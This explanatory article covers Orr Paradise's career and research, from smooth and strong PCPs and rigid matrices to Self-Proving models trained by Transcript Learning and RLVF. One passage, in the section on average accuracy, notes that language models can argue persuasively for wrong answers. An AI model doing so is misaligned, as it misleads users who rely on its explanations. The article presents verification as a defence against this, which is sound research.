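# Orr Paradise: career and research on proofs, verifiable AI and whale communication

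## Who is Orr Paradise, and how did his career develop?

Orr Paradise is a theoretical computer scientist who works on proof systems, the branch of complexity theory that studies how a party with little computing power can check the claims of a powerful party it does not trust. He is a postdoctoral fellow at the AI Center of EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and a researcher with Project CETI, a nonprofit that tries to decipher the communication of sperm whales. In his work on proofs, he has recently turned to AI models that prove their own answers correct. Motivated by whale communication, he also studies unsupervised translation, in which a system learns to translate between two languages from separate samples of each, with no example translations.

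### The post at EPFL

Paradise's fellowship project is titled "Self-proving models: Generative AI with provable correctness guarantees". On the EPFL AI Center's *Postdoctoral Fellows* page, he writes that AI systems make mistakes, which could cause failures or security holes in fields such as code generation and circuit design. He proposes a model that must convince a checking algorithm that each answer is correct, much as a student might convince "a skeptical teacher through a back-and-forth dialogue". He limits the project to "domains where formal specifications exist", meaning problems for which someone can write down exactly what counts as a correct answer.

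His four hosts are Professors Nicolas Flammarion, Thomas Bourgeat, Lenaïc Chizat and Viktor Kuncak. Flammarion and Chizat work on the theory of machine learning, while Bourgeat and Kuncak work on proving hardware and software correct, so together they cover both halves of the project. The fellowship requires only two labs. According to the EPFL AI Center's *New Call for Postdoctoral Fellowships*, which announced the programme's first round, fellows receive a salary for up to two years and 5,000 Swiss francs a year for research and travel, and have wide freedom to choose their research.

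Paradise moved from California to Switzerland in 2025. A Cambridge seminar notice (Paradise, 2025) still listed him at UC Berkeley on 9 January, but by October *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) listed him at EPFL and Project CETI. The EPFL AI Center's list of current members, *Our Fellows & Researchers*, includes him among the postdoctoral researchers. He almost certainly joined through the first round of the EPFL fellowship, which was open to final-year doctoral students and closed to applications on 29 November 2024, because the second round did not close until 3 November 2025 (EPFL, 2025). The fellowship has a two-year limit, so his would then end by the autumn of 2027.

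Older web pages still place Paradise at Berkeley, and one gives conflicting affiliations. The page for his undated Warwick seminar talk, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, lists him as "Research Scientist, DeepMind, UK", but the biography on the same page describes him as a PhD student at Berkeley and doesn't mention DeepMind. The DeepMind label is probably a mistake by whoever prepared the page.

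### From the Weizmann Institute to Berkeley

Paradise took his master's degree at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, where Oded Goldreich supervised him. Goldreich helped found the modern theory of cryptography and has written extensively on proof systems. Paradise then joined the Theory of Computation group at UC Berkeley for his doctorate, with Shafi Goldwasser and Avishay Tal as his advisers.

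His publication record begins in 2020 with two papers on probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), which are written proofs that a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen places. He wrote one alone and the other with Tal, Amey Bhangale and Prahladh Harsha. Machine learning and whale communication entered his work in 2022, and a translation paper from November of that year gives Project CETI as his second affiliation. The bibliography page *Orr Paradise* lists 18 publications between 2020 and 2025. These include a correction, as well as preprints and journal versions of the same work, so the number of separate pieces of research is closer to a dozen.

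In the last year of his doctorate, people concerned with AI safety became interested in Paradise's work on self-proving models. In *October Paper Club*, Dougherty (2024) proposed it to an online reading group on "guaranteed safe" AI, a research programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. Paradise joined the group's discussion that October. The following February, FAR.AI, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, announced a session at which he and Goldwasser would present the same work to a small group of specialists.

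He has kept up his connection with Goldwasser since leaving. In spring 2026, she and the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan taught MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), a course on using cryptographic tools to make machine learning trustworthy. Paradise gave the 19 March lecture, according to *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*, the lecture notes by two students on the course, Zhao and Kang (2026).

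### Provers and verifiers

Nearly all of his research on proofs uses a small set of terms, which an example with two socks can explain. Alice has one red sock and one green sock. Her friend Bob is color-blind, and the socks look identical to him. Alice claims that the colors differ, and Bob wants to know whether this is true without having to trust her.

Bob holds one sock in each hand and puts both hands behind his back. He flips a coin. On heads he swaps the socks, and on tails he leaves them alone. Then he shows them again and asks Alice whether he swapped them. If the colors differ, she can see the answer and will be right every time. If she is lying and the socks are the same color, they look the same either way, so she can only guess and will be right half the time. Bob repeats the test twenty times and believes her only if she never makes a mistake. A liar passes all twenty rounds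 with probability 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

Alice is the *prover*, the powerful but untrusted party that tries to convince a checker that a claim is true. She is powerful here because she can see color. Bob is the *verifier*, who follows a simple procedure to accept or reject the claim. In the research, the verifier is an efficient algorithm. Their exchange is an *interactive proof*, in which the verifier questions the prover over one or more rounds before deciding.

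Two guarantees make the procedure worth something. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can get every true claim accepted. *Soundness* means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with a small probability, the soundness error. Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, the slides for his MIT lecture, writes the two conditions for a claim φ, a prover P and a verifier V as follows:

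- Completeness: there is an honest prover P such that, for every correct φ, Pr[P convinces V to accept φ] = 100%.
- Soundness: for every incorrect φ and every lying prover P, Pr[P convinces V to accept φ] ≤ δ.

The number δ is the soundness error. With the socks it is 1/2 after one round and 1/2ᴿ after R rounds, so Bob can make it as small as he likes by asking more questions. The slides also list efficiency as a requirement. The verifier must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and there should be few rounds and short messages.

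Completeness requires only that one good prover exist, while soundness must hold against every prover, including one far cleverer than the test's designers had in mind. Bob doesn't need to know anything about Alice's character or methods, because he is protected by the fact that she cannot see his coin. If he announced the pattern of swaps in advance, she could memorize the answers and the test would be worthless.

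Many proofs can be checked without a conversation between prover and verifier. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Combine Two Beautiful Proof Methods* (2024) gives the example of a map that someone claims to have filled in with three colors so that no two neighboring regions match. Finding such a coloring can be very hard, but a verifier can easily check one by looking at each border. Problems of this kind, where a correct solution serves as its own short proof, make up the class NP. Interactive proofs extend this idea, and their history at Berkeley predates Paradise's time there. According to Quanta, Goldwasser and Silvio Micali were graduate students at the university when they began to wonder how to prevent cheating in online poker. A player would have to prove things about cards that the others could not see.

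In 1990, complexity theorists proved the theorem IP = PSPACE, which showed how much the verifier's questions add. Any claim that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory (polynomial in the length of the claim), however long the computation takes, has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier. Paradise begins his lecture with the theorem, describing it as a way to establish trust with "a more powerful, untrusted computational entity". He then asks his audience who that entity might be, and the rest of the lecture is about AI models.

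### The dissertation

Paradise completed his doctorate in 2025 with a dissertation titled *On Proofs and Translation*. Its two parts match his two lines of research.

The part on proofs begins with "rectangular" PCPs, in which the proof is a square matrix and the verifier uses one portion of its randomness to pick a row and an independent portion to pick a column. It then covers Self-Proving models, trained models that give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. It also includes pseudointelligence, a less well-known idea that Paradise developed with Shikhar Murty and Pratyusha Sharma and published in 2023. The name alludes to pseudorandomness. Cryptographers call a string of bits pseudorandom if no efficient test can tell it from a truly random one, so the notion depends on the power of the tests. Murty, Paradise and Sharma similarly argue that a claim about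 a language model's ability means little until one specifies the evaluator. In their framework, the evaluator is itself a learned system, and evaluation becomes an interactive proof between evaluator and model.

The part on translation covers when a system could learn to translate without example translations or shared linguistic structure. It gives mathematical bounds on how much data this would take in simplified models of language. It ends with WhAM, a model that generates synthetic codas, the short patterned sequences of clicks that sperm whales use to communicate.

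Paradise's work on proofs and his work on whale communication have little in common on the surface, but they are more closely related in the paper he wrote after his dissertation. In it, he and his colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether a whale-to-English translator works, and whether its English output alone might be enough to judge it. His work on self-proving models also begins with the problem of checking a system's output without knowing the right answer.

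### Collaborators and the Simons Institute

Theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically, and the main papers in both lines of research follow that custom, so the order of names doesn't indicate who did what.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of his advisers, worked with him on both lines of research, co-writing the Self-Proving paper and the main translation paper. She helped to invent interactive proofs and received the 2012 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for her work in cryptography. Avishay Tal, his other adviser, is a complexity theorist who co-wrote the paper on rectangular PCPs. The Self-Proving paper's other two authors are Noga Amit, then also at Berkeley, and Guy Rothblum, then at Apple. The paper was first released in May 2024 as *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024). NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning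 conferences, accepted it in 2025 under a different title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

On the translation side, his closest collaborators are Adam Tauman Kalai and David Gruber. Kalai, a machine-learning researcher, was at Microsoft Research when *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) appeared, and had moved to OpenAI by the 2025 paper on evaluating translators. Gruber, the marine biologist who founded Project CETI, co-wrote both papers. Paradise has also worked with the project's whale researchers in their own field. *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026), a study of the acoustics of codas, cites a 2026 article in *Bioacoustics* that he wrote with M. Assayag, S. Gero and R. Diamant, on statistical relations between the coda sequences of pairs of whales off Dominica.

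Paradise is connected to the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing through Goldwasser, whose student he was. The Institute, a research center on the Berkeley campus, opened in 2012 with $60 million from the Simons Foundation. According to Berkeley News' *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute*, she succeeded its founding director, Richard Karp, on 1 January 2018. Paradise's papers from 2022 to 2025 list Berkeley, Project CETI and EPFL as his affiliations, but not the Institute. The Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness, which helped to fund the Self-Proving paper, is a separate research programme.

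### Other papers and teaching

Several of Paradise's papers belong to neither line of research. At NeurIPS 2022, he, Micah Carroll and colleagues presented UniMASK, which trains a single transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to fill in missing parts of a record of situations and actions, so that it can handle several kinds of decision problem. That same year, he and four co-authors presented a paper at BuildSys, a conference on energy-efficient buildings, on how an attacker could poison the data of a reinforcement-learning system that sets energy prices.

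In a 2024 preprint, he worked with Ferhat Erata, Goldwasser and others on learning randomized reductions, which are formulas that recover a function's value at one point from its values at random points. For example, a linear function f satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so a user can pick r at random and get the right value at x even from a program that fails there, as long as it fails on few inputs. In a paper at PODC 2024, a distributed computing conference, he and four colleagues studied how much communication a group needs to compute a joint result from private inputs when participants may abort the computation.

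Paradise also teaches at JamCoders, a free summer camp on algorithms for high-school students in Kingston, Jamaica. He was its head teaching assistant during his doctorate and is now a lecturer. He wrote a paper about the camp with Daniel Fokum and colleagues, which appeared in 2024 at the main conference on computer science education.

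## What did his early work on probabilistically checkable proofs establish?

Paradise's first two papers concern probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs). In the first, he constructed PCPs whose verifier reads every part of the proof equally often and rejects a flawed proof with probability proportional to how flawed it is. In the second, he and three co-authors used a new kind of PCP to construct rigid matrices, which complexity theorists have sought since the 1970s to show that some problems need large circuits.

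### How a PCP works

Even if the three-colored map has no correct coloring, the prover may find a coloring with only one bad border out of 10,000. A verifier that checks one border at random will miss the mistake 9,999 times out of 10,000. An ordinary proof can have a single error anywhere in it, so the verifier has to read the whole proof to be sure of finding it.

A PCP is a proof rewritten in a redundant form so that any error shows up in many places. One such form, the Hadamard code, lists the sum of every subset of a message's bits, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If two messages differ in a single bit, their encodings differ in exactly half of their positions.

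A dishonest prover might write down a table that doesn't encode any message. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised a test for this. It treats the table as a function f. The verifier picks two random positions x and y, reads f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and accepts if the first two values add up to the third. A genuine encoding always passes, while a table far from every genuine encoding often fails. Further random checks test whether the encoded message solves the original problem. A false claim has no solution to encode, so any attempted proof of it fails a large share of the possible checks.

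A PCP must again satisfy completeness and soundness, with a soundness error of at most 1/2. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, states that every NP proof has a PCP version that is only polynomially longer and that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of randomly chosen places, however long the proof is. *Robust PCPs of Proximity and Shorter PCPs* (Harsha, 2004) notes that three bits are enough. The Hadamard code alone would make the proof exponentially long, so the theorem also needs more compact codes.

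### Smooth and strong PCPs

Soundness concerns only false claims, so a sound verifier might almost never reject a flawed proof of a true claim. A question from the complexity theorist Irit Dinur led Paradise to this problem, which became the subject of his master's thesis under Goldreich. *Smooth and Strong PCPs* (Paradise, 2020) studied two properties of PCPs, smoothness and strongness.

- A PCP is *strong* if the verifier rejects an alleged proof with probability at least α·δ. Here δ is the fraction of places in which the proof differs from the nearest correct one, and α is a fixed positive constant.
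- A PCP is *smooth* if the verifier is equally likely to read each place in the proof.

Smoothness makes a PCP tolerant of small errors. If the verifier reads q places and a fraction δ of the proof is wrong, it reads an error with probability at most q·δ. A PCP that is both smooth and strong therefore has a rejection probability between α·δ and q·δ, so we can estimate δ from the rejection rate, up to a constant factor.

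Dinur, Goldreich and Tom Gur had already built strong PCPs, but their verifier read some parts of the proof far more often than others. In his comments on Paradise's *Smooth and Strong PCPs*, Goldreich wrote that the paper resolved a problem the three had left open. The paper's main theorem is that every set in NP has a smooth and strong PCP of polynomial length that needs a constant number of queries. Paradise also showed that the correct proofs correspond one to one with the solutions of the original problem, and that an efficient procedure converts each solution into its proof.

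He kept the construction from the original proof of the PCP theorem, which combines two kinds of verifier, and analyzed it more closely. An outer verifier, based on the compact Reed–Muller code, randomly chooses some places in the proof and a test that their contents must pass. An inner verifier, based on the Hadamard code, then carries out the test by reading only a few bits. For the combination to be strong, the outer verifier must be *robust*, meaning that when the whole proof is far from correct, the contents of the chosen places must, on average, be far from passing the test.

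Smoothness required a change to the construction, because the Hadamard part consists of a short piece and a much longer one. If the pieces have 10 and 1,000 bits and the verifier reads one random bit of each, it reads any given bit of the short piece 100 times as often as any given bit of the long one. Paradise therefore included more copies of the short piece, in this example 100 for each copy of the long one. A prover could cheat by making the copies different, so the new verifier runs the old test on a random copy of each piece and then, for each piece, compares one of the bits it read with the same bit in another copy. This adds one query per piece and divides α by three.

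A reviewer found a problem with the smoothness of the Reed–Muller part in an earlier version. The bibliography *Orr Paradise* lists both the 2021 journal article in *Computational Complexity* and a correction from the same year.

The theorem also has a consequence for hardness of approximation, the study of problems where even a roughly correct solution is hard to find. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each satisfied when at least one of three conditions on true-or-false variables holds. The PCP theorem implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas, in which some assignment satisfies every clause, from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Paradise proved that this remains hard when each variable appears in a bounded number of clauses and the satisfiable formulas are *stable*, meaning that the number of clauses an assignment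 violates is proportional to its distance from the nearest solution.

Paradise's result implies that knowing the distance to a solution only up to a constant factor isn't enough to find one quickly. In a stable formula, the number of violated clauses gives this rough distance. With the exact distance, one could find a solution quickly by changing one variable at a time and keeping the changes that reduce the distance.

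Friggstad, Khodamoradi and Salavatipour had assumed this hardness in studying k-means clustering, the problem of choosing k centers close to a set of data points. They studied data sets whose best clustering stays the same when the distances change slightly. Earlier research had shown that enough of this stability makes the problem easy. Paradise's result removed the assumption, so their theorem now states that with less stability, even approximate clustering is hard unless efficient randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

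### Rigid matrices

Researchers soon used smooth PCPs outside the study of proofs. In 2019 Josh Alman and Lijie Chen used the ones from Paradise's paper in a new construction of rigid matrices, which required the PCPs to be smooth but not strong. In *Rigid Matrices From Rectangular PCPs* (2020), Bhangale, Harsha, Paradise and Tal asked whether PCPs with more structure would give better matrices. Bhangale, Harsha and Paradise did this work during a programme on proofs at the Simons Institute. The paper was presented at FOCS 2020, a leading theory conference, and the journal version appeared in 2024.

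The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. A matrix is *rigid* if its rank stays high even after someone changes many of its entries. The 4 × 4 identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, has the highest possible rank, 4, but it is not rigid, because changing three of the 1s to 0s reduces its rank to 1. Reducing the rank of an N × N identity matrix to ρ takes only N − ρ changes among its N² entries. For a typical random matrix, it requires changing a constant fraction of all the entries, unless ρ is close to N.

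A matrix is (Δ, ρ)-rigid if its rank stays above ρ whenever at most Δ of its entries are changed. Bhangale and colleagues use matrices with entries 0 and 1, again counting 1 + 1 as 0.

Leslie Valiant introduced rigidity in 1977 to prove lower bounds on circuits. If a small, shallow circuit multiplies an input vector by a fixed matrix, removing a few of its wires can leave each output dependent on only a few inputs. The matrix is then the sum of a low-rank matrix, which accounts for the removed wires, and a matrix with few nonzero entries, which accounts for the remaining wires, so it is not rigid. Valiant concluded that a matrix that is (N^(1+ε), N/log log N)-rigid, for some constant ε > 0, needs a circuit of more than linear size or more than logarithmic depth.

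Random matrices are rigid enough with high probability, but a lower bound for a specific problem requires an *explicit* matrix, one that an efficient algorithm can write down. According to Golovnev's *Matrix Rigidity* (2020), a random n × n matrix of 0s and 1s needs about n²/log n gates in a circuit made of linear operations, while the best lower bound for any explicit matrix was about 3n.

Alexander Razborov found a use for matrices at the other extreme, which are far from every matrix of quite low rank. If no change to a constant fraction of a matrix's entries could bring its rank down to 2^((log log N)^ω(1)), a little more than any power of log N, a long-sought lower bound would follow in communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together.

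### Rectangular PCPs

Bhangale and colleagues connect proofs with matrices through *rectangular* PCPs, which appear in Paradise's dissertation. In these PCPs, one set of random coins determines the rows of the verifier's queries, and an independent set determines the columns.

The Hadamard test from earlier works this way. Its random positions x and y are strings of bits, and the verifier can split each into halves, x = (x₁, x₂) and y = (y₁, y₂). The three queries then have rows x₁, y₁ and x₁ + y₁, and columns x₂, y₂ and x₂ + y₂. The rows therefore depend on one set of coins and the columns on another.

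Another component of a short PCP, the sum-check, can't be made fully rectangular. The PCP is therefore only *almost rectangular*, meaning that a small third set of coins affects both rows and columns. It also had to be smooth, and the standard ways of making a PCP smooth can destroy its rectangular structure. Much of the paper is about getting both properties at once.

### Why proofs of hard claims are rigid

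The "hard claims" in the paper's subtitle, *Hard Claims Have Complex Proofs*, come from the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem. The theorem guarantees a set of claims that an algorithm can decide in 2ⁿ steps by guessing a proof and checking it, where n is the length of the claim, but that no algorithm of this kind can decide in 2ⁿ/n steps. The PCP for such a claim has about 2ⁿ bits, so as a matrix it has N ≈ 2^(n/2) rows.

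Suppose that, from some length onward, every true claim has a correct proof that is not rigid. The proof is then close to a matrix of low rank ρ, which is the product A·B of an N × ρ matrix and a ρ × N matrix. This would allow a faster way to decide the claims:

1. Guess A and B, which together have far fewer entries than the full proof.
2. For each setting of the shared coins and each query, form a table of the bits that the verifier would read, with a row for each outcome of the row coins and a column for each outcome of the column coins. Because the PCP is rectangular, this table is also a product of two thin matrices, made by copying rows of A and columns of B. Its rank is at most ρ.
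3. Calculate the verifier's exact acceptance probability by counting the 1s in these tables and in sums of them. Timothy Chan and Ryan Williams had found an algorithm that counts the 1s in a low-rank matrix without examining every entry.
4. Accept the claim if the probability is at least s, the soundness error.

The procedure gives the right answer. If the claim is true, some guess A·B differs from a correct proof in at most a fraction (1 − s)/q of its entries, where q is the number of queries. By smoothness, the verifier accepts that guess with probability at least 1 − q·(1 − s)/q = s. If the claim is false, then by soundness the verifier accepts any given guess with probability below s.

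The counting algorithm takes N^(2−Ω(1/log ρ)) steps, so it saves more time when the rank is lower. When ρ is 2^(n/(K log n)) for a large enough constant K, the whole procedure takes at most about 2ⁿ/n steps. The hierarchy theorem rules out a procedure this fast, so for infinitely many n, every correct proof of the hard claim is a rigid matrix.

These N × N matrices differ in more than δN² entries from every matrix of rank at most 2^(log N/Ω(log log N)), where δ is a positive constant. Alman and Chen's earlier result held for ranks up to 2^((log N)^(1/4−ε)). For a matrix with 2^65,536 rows, the two limits are roughly 2^4,096 and 2^16, ignoring the constants.

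### What the construction leaves open

The matrices are less explicit than Valiant and Razborov wanted. An FNP machine produces them by guessing a matrix and then checking it in polynomial time, which it does by running the PCP verifier on every possible sequence of coin flips. No ordinary computer can make the right guess on demand. Different successful guesses may give different matrices, though all are rigid. Producing the same matrix each time requires a machine that can call a solver for NP problems.

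The result also holds only for infinitely many N, because the hierarchy theorem doesn't show which input lengths are hard. The rank is far below Valiant's N/log log N. It is well above what Razborov's argument needs, but that argument also requires a fast way to compute any single entry of the matrix, which the construction doesn't provide.

Bhangale and colleagues identify the counting algorithm as the only obstacle to much higher ranks. Their proof would give matrices that are rigid for rank N^0.999 if an algorithm could count, even approximately, the 1s in an N × N matrix of that rank in slightly fewer than N² steps.

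### Rigidity in late 2026

Fully explicit constructions have advanced slowly. *Spiky Rank and Its Applications to Rigidity and Circuits* (2026) describes the best ones as falling well short of both Valiant's and Razborov's requirements. In *Superlogarithmic-Rank Matrix Rigidity for the Walsh-Hadamard Transform* (August 2026), Alman proved a bound for a standard matrix of 1s and −1s that a computer can easily write down. With arithmetic modulo 3, changing 1% of its entries can't reduce its rank to (log N)²/80 or below. Earlier such bounds for explicit matrices reached only a constant times log N. Alman's rank bound is much lower than the one Paradise and his co-authors achieved, but the matrix can be constructed without guessing, and the bound holds for every N = 2ⁿ with n ≥ 2,000. Alman first proved the theorem without AI. ChatGPT 5.6 then helped shorten the proof and suggested its central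 inequality.

Constructing explicit rigid matrices over the rational numbers was still an open problem in September, according to *Improved Algorithms for the Remote Point Problem* (2026). The known examples have entries so large that writing one down takes exponentially many bits.

Another approach is *range avoidance*, the problem of finding a string that a given circuit with more output bits than input bits never outputs. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) includes rigidity as an example. The circuit's input describes a low-rank matrix and a short list of changes, and its output is the resulting matrix, so any matrix it never outputs is rigid. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (November 2026) noted that an efficient algorithm for range avoidance would therefore construct rigid matrices, even if it relied on a solver for NP problems.

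AI has meanwhile proved the kind of circuit bound that Valiant wanted from rigidity. In November 2026 OpenAI showed that the Fourier transform, an explicit linear map, needs N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) linear gates, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. This number grows faster than N. Valiant's argument could not have given the result, because researchers had already shown that the Fourier matrix is not rigid enough.

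OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication, released at the same time, implies a similar bound for ordinary Boolean circuits that decide whether all the words in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the step from OpenAI's theorem to Boolean circuits. For a list with n bits in total, the circuit needs at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates, for some unspecified constant η > 0. The bound applies to circuits of any depth, including the shallow ones Valiant had in mind.

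## How can an AI model prove that its answer is correct?

A computer-checked proof lets people rely on an AI's mathematical result without trusting the AI that found it. Most AI answers come without such a proof. In their 2024 paper on Self-Proving models, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and a fourth co-author proposed training a model to prove each of its answers to a simple checking program.

### Average accuracy and single answers

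Developers usually report a model's accuracy as an average over many test questions. Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he doesn't know whether this answer is correct. He could ask for an explanation, but language models can also argue persuasively for wrong answers.

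The difference matters more when the stakes are high. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of student notes on Paradise's 17 March lecture at MIT, compares Bob to a patient facing a risky procedure. The patient may know that one person in 100 dies, but mostly wants to know who that person will be.

### Verifiability

The definition of a Self-Proving model assumes a task with a correct answer for every input. Someone writes a verifier V for the task by hand and proves that it is complete and sound. The model then answers and defends its answer:

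1. The model receives an input x and gives an answer y.
2. The verifier sends a question and the model replies. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The verifier accepts or rejects y.

The model's *Verifiability* is the probability that it gets through all this successfully on a typical input. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and P_θ for the model itself, then

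ver(θ) = Pr[V accepts y after questioning P_θ],

where x comes from a distribution μ of typical inputs and y is the model's answer to x. A model is β-Self-Proving if its Verifiability is at least β.

The formula doesn't mention the correct answer, but high Verifiability implies high accuracy. Let s be the verifier's soundness error. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

β ≤ Pr[V accepts] = Pr[y is correct and V accepts] + Pr[y is wrong and V accepts] ≤ Pr[y is correct] + s.

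The model is therefore correct with probability at least β − s. For example, with a Verifiability of 96% and a soundness error of 1%, it is correct at least 95% of the time.

Soundness helps Bob with his own question because it holds for every input and against every model, including one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. If 42 is wrong, the verifier accepts it with probability at most s.

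Verifiability is only an average, so a model may fail to prove a correct answer, and a rejection doesn't show that the answer is wrong. Bob can ask again or find a better model, but each new attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to be accepted. Over k attempts, the chance that a wrong answer is accepted at least once can be as high as k · s, so s should be much smaller than 1/k.

Amit and colleagues also extend the definition to tasks with several correct answers and to tasks where a close answer is good enough, such as estimating how many primes are below a given number. In every case the verifier should need less computation than an honest prover, because otherwise it could work out the answer itself.

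### A proof for the greatest common divisor

The paper's worked example is the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. Suppose a model claims that GCD(212, 159) = 53. Its proof is the pair (1, −1), and the verifier makes two checks:

- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.
- 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples, including 53. So no common divisor is larger than 53, and the second check confirms that 53 is a common divisor.

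A claim of 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. A claim of 1 passes the divisibility check, but no pair can prove it, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The soundness error is zero. The verifier needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, while finding the pair takes a longer procedure called the extended Euclidean algorithm.

### Transcript Learning

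Completeness guarantees that a good prover exists, but it doesn't provide a model that can do the prover's job. Amit and colleagues give two training methods. Transcript Learning (TL) trains the model to imitate records of successful proofs:

1. Draw typical inputs and let an honest prover convince the verifier on each one. Record the answer, the questions and the replies as a transcript.
2. For each transcript, calculate the probability α that the model assigns to each token (a word fragment, digit or symbol) that the prover sent, given everything before it.
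3. Change the parameters so that those tokens become more likely. The update is θ ← θ + λ · (product of all the α) · (sum of all the ∇log α), where λ is a small step size and ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest.

The product is the probability that the model reproduces the prover's whole side of the transcript, so on average the update increases the model's *agreement* with the recorded proofs. Agreement is a lower bound on Verifiability, because the verifier accepts any proof that matches an accepted transcript but may also accept others. For 212 and 159, the pair (4, −5) is as valid as (1, −1), but TL gives the model no credit for it.

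Zhao and Kang record a reason from Paradise's second lecture for training a prover even when an honest one is already available. The trained model may take less computation to run, because it needs to handle only typical inputs, while the honest prover must handle the hardest ones too.

When proofs are hard to find, it may be possible to make training examples by creating the proof first and then the problem. For example, finding the prime factors of p − 1 for a large prime p is generally hard, but one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns specific to the procedure that generated them.

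They also prove that TL works under certain conditions. To reach an expected Verifiability of at least 1 − ε, it needs

N ≥ 4 · C² · B² · L² / ε²

transcripts. C is the largest number of tokens in a proof, and L limits how sharply the model's log-probabilities can change with its parameters. The theorem assumes that some parameters of size at most B give an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2. It also assumes that agreement is a *concave* function of the parameters, which means roughly that it has a single peak and a learner that keeps climbing will reach it.

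Amit and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks generally violate the concavity assumption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success for a language model. But it suggests why short proofs are valuable, since doubling the proof length quadruples the bound on the number of transcripts.

### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) needs no honest prover. The model generates its own attempts:

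1. Draw an input and let the model answer it.
2. Run the verifier's code to produce each question, and let the model reply.
3. If the verifier rejects, discard the attempt. If it accepts, change the parameters so that every token the model produced becomes more likely.

Verifiability is the total probability of all the transcripts that the verifier would accept. Differentiating that sum gives the RLVF gradient formula:

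∇ver(θ) = E[Acc · Σ ∇log p_θ(token)].

Acc is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. The sum is over every token the model sent, and p_θ(token) is the probability the model gave that token in context. E is the average over inputs and attempts. RLVF's updates follow this direction on average, so they raise Verifiability itself, whereas TL raises only a lower bound on it.

The factor Acc also explains why RLVF needs a partly trained model. If the verifier accepts one attempt in a million, the other 999,999 produce no update. The model also gets no feedback during an attempt, only acceptance or rejection at the end. Amit and colleagues therefore recommend starting with TL and switching to RLVF once the model can prove a reasonable share of its answers. They have not proved that RLVF converges.

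The method resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide a model's training, but a verifier is much cheaper to consult than a person. Amit and colleagues presented the paper at a 2024 workshop on human feedback for AI alignment at the machine-learning conference ICML.

### The GCD experiment

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on a transformer with 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny compared with most language models. They trained it from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then measured how often it could prove its answers on 1,000 pairs that weren't in the training data.

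| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| TL | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| TL, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| TL with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain TL, the model was right almost every time but could prove only three answers in five. A user who accepted only proven answers would have rejected more than a third of the correct ones.

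The best results came from showing the model some steps of Euclid's algorithm before each proof. For 46 and 39, the proof is (−11, 13), which is hard to guess at once but easier to reach through the successive remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1. The trained model writes such steps first, and a simple program removes them before the verifier sees the proof.

Amit and colleagues tried different limits on how many steps of Euclid's algorithm the training examples included. At every limit, the model proved more answers than it could have by only carrying out the steps it was shown. A model that had learned only those steps should fail on pairs that need more steps than the examples included.

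The gain from RLVF is less certain. The paper's table shows a rise from 60.3% to 78.3%, while its text gives a rise from 40% to 79.3%, and a figure starts at 48%. The difference between the final values is within the sampling error of a 1,000-pair test, but the differences between the starting values are not, so RLVF added somewhere between 18 and 39 percentage points. The single RLVF run also took more than a month on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for a run with intermediate steps.

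The experiment shows that a small model can learn to prove its answers, but GCD is an easy case. Euclid's algorithm already solves it quickly and reliably, so a neural network isn't needed. The proof is also a single message, with no questions from the verifier, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn to answer the unpredictable questions that give interactive proofs their extra power.

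### Verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks where a program can score its output. Lambert and colleagues used it in November 2024 to train the model Tülu 3, and other researchers have since applied it to medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics. Amit and colleagues write that RLVR "implements RLVF", with an added penalty for moving too far from the original model.

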